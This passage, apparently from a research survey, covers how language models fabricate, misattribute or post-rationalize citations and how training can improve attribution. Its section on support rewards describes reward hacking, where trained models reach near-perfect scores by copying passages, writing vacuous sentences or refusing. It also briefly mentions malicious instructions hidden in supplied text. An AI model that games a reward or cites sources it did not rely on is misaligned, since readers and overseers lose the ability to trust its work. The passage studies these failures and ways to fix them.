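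By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If those trends continued through December, the four repositories would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. The method can't identify which individual references are invented, and it misses references that give a real title but the wrong authors.

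Existing checks stopped few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% got past arXiv's moderators. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. These references also distort credit, because the real scientists they named had 68.8% more publications than people named in comparable genuine references.

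The problem seems to have grown since then. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references by hand in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The chairs of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected hundreds of submissions because of invented references. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, collected 957 fabricated references from ICLR 2026 and another conference, and built a detector that caught 97.1% of them. The detector compares the title, authors, venue, year and identifier separately, so it can also show an editor which detail of a real reference is wrong.

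That 97.1% is recall, since the collection contained no genuine references. At arXiv's rate of about 4 invented references per 1,000, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10 genuine references for every 4 invented ones, so an editor would still need to check each flag by hand.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

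The researchers then varied how many *tool calls*, such as searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: working links | GPT-5.4: supported claims | Claude Opus 4.6: working links | Claude Opus 4.6: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

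When models searched more, their links still worked, but support for their claims in the cited sources fell by 42 percentage points on average. Checking whether a few links open would not reveal this decline.

The exact figures depend on how the test assigns citations to claims. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model whose citation supported only the last sentence would lose points for the others. They also used a model as the judge, calibrated on 50 to 100 human-reviewed verdicts, and counted uncertain cases as failures.

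They blame information overload for the decline. Evidence from research systems that divide the work among several models suggests a more specific cause, which is summarizing many documents at once. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each model in three such systems wrote with what it had received. Models that summarized one document at a time made few mistakes, but in Nvidia's AI-Q, the model that summarized all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences.

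Hirsch and colleagues sorted the mistakes into four types. A sentence could be unsupported by anything the model had received, rely on material that came without a citation, drop its citation, or keep only some of the citations it needed. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports started with the *orchestrator*, the model that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements. The rest were citation mistakes, where the model had received the information but the report did not fully cite it. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it source excerpts instead of another model's notes raised citation recall by 5%.

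A cited document may also support only a weaker version of a claim. Singha Roy and colleagues looked for conclusions that overstate the cited documents, for example by turning a result from one experiment into a general rule. A model scored each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. On one set of research questions, the share scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of such verdicts.

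Within any one system, reports that cited more documents hardly overstated their conclusions more, which counts somewhat against the overload explanation. What the model had read mattered more, provided it was also told to match its claims to the evidence. When the researchers gave Sonnet 5 both these instructions and the full text of the pages it had cited, its share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Luna's fell from 29% to 12%. Neither the instructions nor the full text worked nearly as well alone.

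The newest models still overstate their sources. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models such as GPT-6 Astra whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. Each question came from a newly accepted paper, which Zyskind hid from the search. The models claimed 43 times that some other paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims, which is a good argument for adding a separate check after the answer is written.

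Short answers seem to be better supported than long reports. Petrova (2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support (*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't...*).

### Missing sources, copies and unmarked quotations

Models also fail to cite pages that they may have used. In Amani and colleagues' data, 14% to 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Some of these claims could have come from the model's weights and happened to agree with an uncited page. But if even half came from the uncited pages, many writers are getting no credit.

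A model that cites a copy of a document credits the wrong source. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested AI search tools for this error, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described the test in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt of each article to eight tools, for 1,600 queries in all. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. All the excerpts were easy to trace, since an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

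The tools often gave wrong answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The tools also invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citation. The tools are now old, but few newer tests would detect a citation to a copy, because a copied page supports a claim just as well as the original. Amani and colleagues found that models favor pages on popular websites. If a large news site reposted the historian's ferry page, models could easily cite the news site instead.

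Tests of citation support miss unmarked quotations for a similar reason, and can even score them highly. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited that same passage. Its citation scores were almost perfect, and only a separate measure of fluency revealed the problem, because the passage was much longer than a human answer. An answer that copied the historian's sentence word for word, with a link but no quotation marks, would also get perfect scores for recall and precision. Readers would know where the information came from but would assume the model had worded it.

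This is probably the easiest of the five errors to fix. The system already has the documents it put in the model's input, so ordinary software could compare the answer with them and put quotation marks around any long match.

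## Training models to cite the right document

Developers can train a model to cite better by rewarding it for answers that the retrieved documents support. But documents almost always support sentences copied from them, so a model can raise its reward by copying. A document can also support an answer even if the model didn't rely on it, so training a model to cite the documents it used requires a different kind of reward.

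### How a support reward works

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with the best scores more likely. A common version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). To train a model to write supported answers, it works like this:

1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to the same question from the same retrieved passages.
2. **Check.** A second model, the checker, estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence. A sentence counts as supported if the estimate is at least 50%.
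3. **Reward.** Each answer's reward is the share of its sentences that count as supported.
4. **Compare.** Software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
5. **Update.** Training adjusts the weights so that every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

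If four answers earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, their average is 0.75 and their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training moves the model toward whatever the higher-scoring answers have in common, without using an example of a good answer.

A stricter citation reward would check each sentence only against the passage it cites. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler version above, which checks each sentence against all the passages, in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They call it a faithfulness reward, but it measures whether the passages support a sentence, not whether the model relied on them to write it. A copied sentence passes both checks if any citation it carries points to the passage it came from.

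### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as *copied* if at least half of its words lie in strings of five or more words that also occur in the passages. Otherwise the sentence is *authored*. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which *n_c* are copied and *n_a* are authored. Let *s_c* be the share of the copied sentences that have support, and *s_a* the share of the authored ones. The reward is the number of supported sentences divided by *n*:

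*R* = (*n_c* *s_c* + *n_a* *s_a*) / *n*

If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, then *n_c*/*n* is ρ, *n_a*/*n* is 1 − ρ, and

*R* = ρ*s_c* + (1 − ρ)*s_a* = *s_a* + ρ(*s_c* − *s_a*)

The reward rises with copying whenever the checker finds support for copied sentences more often than for authored ones. Pham and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on ASQA's ambiguous factual questions. Before training, the checker found support for 95.8% of the model's copied sentences and 84.7% of its authored ones. At those rates, the reward is 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.869 if the model copies 20% of its sentences, and 0.936 if it copies 80%. To reach 0.936 while still copying only 20%, the model would have to raise the support rate of its authored sentences to about 93%, which is much harder than copying more.

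Copying helps avoid errors, so a better checker would still give models an incentive to copy. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, 1.9% of copied sentences contained an error, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves.

The table shows Pham and colleagues' results from training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. A *vacuous* sentence is one the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

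| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

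With the support reward alone, the model came close to a perfect score by writing very short answers that were mostly copied. In the end, 81% of its answers had no authored sentence. Llama 3.1 8B earned a reward of 99.8 with even simpler answers that gave almost none of the expected facts. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released."

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's token probabilities move away from their starting values. This kept Qwen's copying near its original level, but its answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. A copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied text from the reward. Pham and colleagues set it so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined nearly two-thirds of the questions.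 With both penalties, the model switched to other sentences that the checker wouldn't reject.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so training makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in the other answer less likely. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so the model can also increase its reward by writing less.

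### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' solution, *Authored-Sentence Credit*, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying.** Less than half of its words lie in strings of five or more words that also occur in the passages.
- **Vacuity.** The checker does not accept the sentence when it has only the question to go on.
- **Support.** The checker gives a probability *p* above 0.5 that the passages support it.

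The credit is 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, which rises from 0 at *p* = 0.5 to 1 at *p* = 1. A sentence with a probability of 0.75 gets 0.58, and one with 0.9 gets 0.85. The model therefore gets more credit for writing sentences to which the checker assigns a high probability than for writing ones that barely pass.

Suppose someone asks when the invented Harrow Lane ferry stopped running, and the retrieved passages include the local historian's page.

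| Sentence in the answer | Test it fails | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Lane ferry stopped running in 1911, when the second flood took the landing stage. | Copying | 0 |
| The ferry eventually stopped running. | Vacuity | 0 |
| A flood closed it in 1912. | Support | 0 |
| A flood in 1911 put an end to the Harrow Lane ferry. | None (*p* = 0.9) | 0.85 |

The method then compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the answers sampled for that question, so a sentence that fails a test never benefits from better sentences around it. If these four sentences were the only ones, their average credit would be 0.21, and training would make the last sentence more likely and the other three less likely.

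Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, training reduced the share of authored sentences that lacked support, by a median of 38%, and increased the number of supported authored sentences per answer, by a median of 46%. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B's share of copied words fell from 39% to 29%, its answers grew from 73 words to 81, and it found about as many expected facts as before. Two models that compared whole answers rated those from the trained models about equal to the original models' answers, and rated the originals above the answers from each of the other training methods.

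Human annotators found a smaller improvement than the automatic judge did. For Llama 3.1 8B on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, the share of sentences they judged unsupported fell by about a quarter after training, from 33.2% to 24.8%. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, which made those responses worse.

The method makes answers more informative but does little to credit sources. A close paraphrase counts as authored, but a reader who gets the historian's finding in new words still needs to know whose finding it is. The trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations, so they weren't just disguising copied sentences. But this reward gives a model no reason to disclose copying, unlike the rewards for admitting faults that a later section covers.

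### Testing whether the model relied on a document

A support reward can't prevent post-rationalized citations, but the removal test can detect them. Software can run this test without sampling new answers by measuring how much less likely the model is to produce the original sentence when the document is removed.

Removing documents one at a time is slow, and it fails when two of them contain the same fact. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid both problems by removing many pieces at once, usually single sentences:

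1. Software randomly keeps or removes each sentence of the supplied documents.
2. The model computes how probable its original statement is, given only the sentences that remain.
3. After repeating this with other random selections, the software fits a linear formula that predicts the statement's probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences were present.
4. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

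In one example, 32 random selections were enough to score 98 sentences. If the input contained two copies of the ferry sentence, both would be missing from about a quarter of the selections. The statement's probability would drop in those cases, so both copies would get a positive weight.

Such scores can also explain mistakes. If an answer gives the ferry's closing year as 1912, a search for supporting text would find nothing, but ContextCite should point to the historian's sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, and when these changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Its main drawbacks are that each statement takes dozens of extra model runs and that the software needs the model's token probabilities, which outside users of commercial models often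 can't get.

### Turning reliance into a training signal

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the removal test to teach a model which sentences to cite. Let *C* be all the supplied text, *E* the sentences that the model cites for a statement *r*, and *C* \ *E* the text without them. The reward combines two measurements:

- The *probability drop*, log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* \ *E*), is large if the statement becomes unlikely without the cited sentences. A large drop means that the citation is necessary.
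- The *probability hold*, log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*), is high if the statement stays likely when the cited sentences are the only text left. A high value means that the citation is sufficient.

The log *p*(*r* | *C*) terms cancel when the two are added, leaving

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* \ *E*)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.20 given all the text, 0.02 without the cited sentences, and 0.16 given only those sentences. The drop is ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30, the hold is ln(0.16/0.20) = −0.22, and the reward is their sum, 2.08. If the model had cited an irrelevant sentence instead, removing that sentence would barely lower the probability and keeping only that sentence would lower it a lot, so the reward would be negative.

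Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite. They sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the model's F1, a score that combines citation recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 on questions about long documents. They then used about 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. Training alone gave an F1 of 77.9, and choosing among ten citations after training gave 79.1.

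The model can exploit this reward too, because the selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues trained on them directly, the model learned to cite more text rather than better text, and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when those were shorter, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%.

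These scores still measure support, as judged by GPT-4o. They show that a signal based on reliance improves support, and this signal is useful because it requires no human labels. But the scores don't show how many post-rationalized citations remain. The selection step also keeps the best of ten citations even if the model relied on none of them.

### Search agents and post-rationalized citations

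Post-rationalized citations seem to be common. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of the citations they tested were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated that experiment with better controls to see whether reinforcement learning for search reduces the problem.

The experiment adds words to a passage instead of removing them. A model writes an answer from five numbered passages and cites one passage for each sentence. Software then copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for that sentence, and the model answers again. The passage that supports the sentence is still there, so the model has no good reason to change its citation.

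In one case, a model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers but never citations. For R-Search, it also rewarded steps of the search. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

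| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 percentage points, so a small improvement is still possible. It also gave every model the same passages. The agents had learned to run their own searches, and the training might help more when they do.

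Another version of the test planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% in the control, where nothing was planted. Without the control, the high rate could have been mistaken for an effect of planting the words.

The test behind the rates in the table can miss post-rationalized citations, because a model that knew who played the Joker before it read anything might keep citing the Ledger article. The test may also count citations that are not post-rationalized. The altered passage contains some of the claim's words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurs.

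They suggest using the same test in training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. That would reward faithfulness more directly than a support check does. But the words would have to go in varied places, because in the experiment they always came at the end of a passage, and a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring endings.

Rewarding only correct answers can also make citation support worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical search agent from the same Qwen2.5 model and measured the share of its claims that had no citation or were not supported by the cited passages.

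| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then a reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then a reward that also requires support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

The reward in the last row gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim cites a passage that supports it, according to a checker. A reward that instead added a bonus for support left 12.8% of claims uncited or unsupported. The strict condition worked better because a correct answer could no longer offset unsupported claims.

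Chen and colleagues then replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for the model trained with the support condition, but by only 5 points for the model trained with the answer-only reward, which evidently drew most of its answers from its weights. The support condition therefore seems to have made the model rely more on the passages as a whole. But Chen and colleagues note that the condition can enforce only that citations support the claims, so individual citations may still be post-rationalized. Copied claims would also satisfy the condition.

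### Finding the source of a claim

So far the documents have been in the model's input already or retrieved by a search tool to answer a question. A harder task is to identify the paper a claim came from. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 130 excerpts from machine-learning papers, each with one citation removed. One excerpt mentions a database of 10,297 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, and the model has to name the paper the database came from.

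Human experts with up to two minutes per excerpt found the right paper 69.7% of the time. Models without search found it 4.2% to 18.5% of the time, partly because Press and colleagues had removed every excerpt that GPT-4o could solve from memory. An agent based on GPT-4o that could search for papers and read them found it 35.3% of the time. In half of the agent's failures that Press and colleagues examined, it had misunderstood the excerpt, for instance by searching for the wrong part of it.

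Those models are now old, and newer systems have closed much of the gap. The agent in *CiteGuard* (2025) searches for candidate papers and validates them before choosing one, and it came close to human performance at finding the correct citation. It searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, so it can't find work that isn't in the index.

*AttriCite* (Choi, Guo et al., 2026) used the same search tools to train a 4-billion-parameter model. For each passage, the model made eight attempts of up to five actions each, such as running a search or inspecting a paper. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the model chose the paper that the passage's author had cited, and 0 otherwise. Training on 350 passages raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from 2025 papers. Without this training, GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7% and Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0%. Using a larger model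 can therefore still be the simpler solution.

Most of the improvement came from better searching. Before training, the cited paper appeared in the model's search results for 58.6% of passages, and the model chose it in 84.2% of those cases. After training, these figures rose to 68.1% and 87.7%. The scores would probably be lower on ordinary passages, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited paper turned up in a simple search for words from the passage.

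All these scores count only the author's own citation as correct, although several papers often fit equally well. Press and colleagues examined 50 excerpts from each of four older collections and judged only 21% of them suitable for such a test. Another 36.5% were too vague to point to one paper, and 28.5% contained no claim that a source could support. CiteME uses hand-picked excerpts to avoid these problems, but two experts working on the same excerpt still gave the same answer only 71% of the time. AttriCite's much larger collection is built automatically, and the process checks that each passage has one citation but not that only one paper fits.

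This matters more in training than in testing, because a model learns to repeat whatever earns the reward. Suppose an author writes about the Harrow Lane ferry and cites a county history that took the closing date from the local historian. An attempt that finds the county history earns 1, while one that finds the historian's page earns 0 and becomes less likely. The model would learn to cite as authors do, including when they credit the wrong person. Human annotators judged CiteGuard's alternative citations relevant too, so a reward could accept any relevant paper. That would remove the penalty for citing the historian, but the county history would still earn 1.

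## Training models to cite or quote what they learned

Unlike a search agent, a model that answers from its weights has no documents to look through. Some researchers have tried to make such models cite sources by giving every training document a name and teaching the model to produce that name along with the facts. On realistic documents, usually more than half of the resulting citations are wrong. Others have trained models to quote their training text more often or less often, but not to tell readers which words are quotations.

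### Why ordinary training leaves no record of sources

During *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, every batch of text adjusts the same weights. Each weight becomes the sum of many small adjustments, with no record of which document contributed what. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training example's influence as spread across so many weights that only difficult analysis after training can recover it.

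Pretraining also does little to teach a model which sources its facts came from. A web page rarely repeats its title after each fact, so a model can learn to predict the page's text without connecting the facts to the title.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions and name its sources without searching. On SciQAG, a set of questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper. Its citations were better on ASQA, whose answers come from Wikipedia, and 23% of them supported the claim. A Wikipedia title is usually the name of the article's subject, so it is often easy to guess.

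One response is to change the model's architecture. Ley and colleagues' PRISM models split each prediction into contributions from a few learned vectors, called *prototypes*, plus a remainder. Training pulls each prototype toward a group of similar passages, so a developer can see which groups contributed to a word. PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary ones on standard tests or came within 2.5 percentage points on average. But because a prototype represents a whole group of passages, it would probably lead from the invented ferry sentence to many texts about closures and floods rather than to the local historian's page.

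### Source-aware training

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, left the architecture alone and changed the training text:

1. **Label.** Software adds a unique identifier to each document.
2. **Pretrain.** An existing model continues pretraining on the labeled documents.
3. **Instruct.** The model trains on questions whose answers end with the identifier of a supporting document. These questions cover only half of the documents.
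4. **Test.** The model answers questions about the other half, which it has read but never practiced citing.

The test data, BioCite, consists of 100,000 synthetic documents. Each lists facts about two to four invented people, such as where they studied, and each fact appears in only one document. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of the people's last names, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". Software restricted the model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to existing identifiers.

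The position of the identifier mattered a great deal. When it appeared only at the start or end of each document, the model could rarely cite documents from the untrained half. With an identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact.

Repeating the identifier after every sentence helped. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the share of correct answers with the right citation fell to 39.8%. But repetition lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

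Khalifa and colleagues found an alternative that needs the identifier only once, at the end of each document. After answering, the model recites the rest of the document until it reaches the identifier. This works for documents a few sentences long, but to cite a real article, the model would have to reproduce pages of text.

None of this worked well without *data augmentation*, which here means training the model on several versions of the same material. Copying each fact into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. Citations improved only when the model trained on each document with its sentences in different orders, presumably because it could no longer associate the identifier with one fixed sequence.

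### One fact in both directions

Huang and colleagues extended the idea to real documents. Their collection of about 392 million tokens combines Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers with RepliQA, a set of fictional documents that the models could not have seen. They used titles as identifiers because models learn them more easily than numbers. Given a paper's text, a small model ranked the right title first 53.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the identifiers were numbers that grouped similar papers together.

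Their baseline, *passive indexing*, adds the title to the end of each passage. *Active indexing* also adds exercises, written by other models, that link titles to facts and facts to titles. Suppose the historian's page is called *Ferries of the Lower Harrow*.

| Training text | What the model is given | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | The page, including the sentence about the Harrow Lane ferry | *Ferries of the Lower Harrow* |
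| Active indexing, source to fact | According to *Ferries of the Lower Harrow*, what ended the Harrow Lane service? | The second flood destroyed its landing stage in 1911. |
| Active indexing, fact to source | Compare how two river crossings closed. | A flood closed the Harrow Lane ferry in 1911 (*Ferries of the Lower Harrow*). A new bridge replaced the Stokely ferry (*Stokely Bridge*). |

To make the source-to-fact exercises, a model picks out the people, places and dates in a document and writes questions about them that mention the document's title. To make the fact-to-source exercises, software takes a passage and finds two to four related passages in other documents. A model then writes a task that draws on all of them, and an answer with a title after each statement.

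The table gives citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. For ASQA and ELI5, which call for long answers, a citation counts as correct if the cited document supports the claim. For SciQAG and RepliQA, it counts only if it names the document the question came from.

| Training | ASQA (Wikipedia) | ELI5 (web pages) | SciQAG (papers) | RepliQA (new documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
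| Citation examples only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Source to fact | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Fact to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The fact-to-source exercises help more because they resemble what users ask for. A user's question rarely includes the source's title, so the model has to supply it after stating the fact.

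The largest gain over passive indexing is 30.2 percentage points, on SciQAG, but even then two-thirds of the citations are wrong. In a comparison of five models, Llama 3.1 8B gained 35.7 points on the same questions, with 39.3% of its citations correct. The best result in that comparison was 40.9%, for Qwen2.5-14B on ASQA. These figures are slightly too low for the short-answer sets because an answer can cite a document that supports it but isn't the expected one. Huang and colleagues found this in 7% of the answers they checked from a model trained on RepliQA.

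Software again restricts the model to titles that exist, so it can't invent a reference, but this makes the remaining errors harder to spot. In one answer, a model wrote that Boston was subsidizing smartphones and cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*. That document is in the collection and has a plausible title, but it doesn't support the claim.

### Memorizing a title and knowing when to cite it

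Passive indexing fails even when the model has memorized the titles. On RepliQA, additional passes through the text increased the share of documents a passively indexed model could identify, from 27.0% to 74.6%, when it was given their full text. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, the share fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the model identified 95.2% of documents from their full text and 54.2% from a question and its own answer.

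A model could also do well by choosing the title most similar to the answer. Huang and colleagues tested this by ranking all 6,822 RepliQA titles by their similarity to each question and answer. The right title ranked 208th on average. Citation precision was 55.9% when the right title was among the most similar and 40.0% when it was among the least similar. The model therefore used hints in the titles but had also learned which facts belonged to which documents.

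Guessing is more of a problem with Wikipedia. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model with no indexing named the right article for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly, so it could evidently identify the topic of some questions it couldn't answer.

Khalifa and colleagues argue that citing from the weights is more faithful than citing retrieved documents, because the same model stores the knowledge and produces the citation. That is plausible for RepliQA, where the model could have learned a fact only from the document or from exercises based on it. But if the model learned a Wikipedia fact before indexing, the fact may have come from any number of pages, and the title it later cites could be post-rationalized. The precision scores can't distinguish post-rationalized citations from faithful ones.

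Retrieval still gives better answers when the search is good. On RepliQA, a model with good search results answered 62.2% of questions correctly, compared with 31.9% for the actively indexed model without search. With mostly poor search results, retrieval's accuracy fell to 19.8%, while a model trained to combine search results with memory reached 36.1%. Citing from memory is therefore most useful as a fallback. It also takes little compute once the model is trained, because a retrieval system processes about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

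### Scale, duplicates and facts with many sources

The exercises for active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as many as in the original documents. At that ratio, Common Pile's 464 billion tokens would need about 3.3 trillion tokens of exercises, more than the 2 trillion tokens Comma trained on in total. Fewer exercise tokens might not be enough, since precision on RepliQA was still rising when the exercises reached 16 times the length of the documents.

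Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying source-aware training only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. That would save a lot of compute, but the historian would get no credit unless the developer considered a small local website worth including.

Duplicate documents are another problem. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates and renamed documents that shared a title, so that every document had exactly one name. If a news site had reposted the historian's page, merging the two pages under the wrong title would train the model to credit the news site. Keeping both would make either title an acceptable source for the same fact, with nothing in training to favor the original. So someone has to work out which page was published first before training starts.

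Readers also need a way to look up the titles. Huang and colleagues had a model write titles for web pages that lacked good ones, and readers could use these titles only if the developer published a list matching them to web addresses.

BioCite is designed to avoid facts with several sources, while CitePretrain's long-answer tests accept any document that supports the claim. A model could correctly cite any page that contains a line as widely copied as Dickens's opening, without indicating which pages it learned the line from.

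Coarser labels, such as the name of a dataset, are easier to learn. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer whenever a developer adds a special marker to the prompt. With five datasets, the models named the right one about 96% of the time. However, a separate 1-billion-parameter model trained to classify the answers was right about 98% of the time, so the high score may mostly reflect how different the datasets were. The method also worked with separate labels for 199 invented authors, but Mo and colleagues leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. A dataset label helps developers find the cause of bad behavior, but it doesn't direct readers to a specific document they can check.

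Other recent methods leave citation for later or rely on search instead. *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model the contents of a document collection but trains it on answers without sources. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a way to turn documents into additional weights while keeping tags for each passage's document and position, so that later training could use the tags for citation. In *Search From the Start* (2026), the pretraining text contains search queries and retrieved evidence, which teaches the model to look facts up.

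None of these papers reports that a large commercial model cites its training documents in this way. The largest model Huang and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, and they tested GPT-4.1 only for comparison, without training it.

### Training models to quote more or less

A model can repeat a source's words without being able to identify the source, so training it to quote doesn't require document identifiers. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes Quote-Tuning, which rewards verbatim text from a trusted collection. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name that instead penalizes verbatim text.

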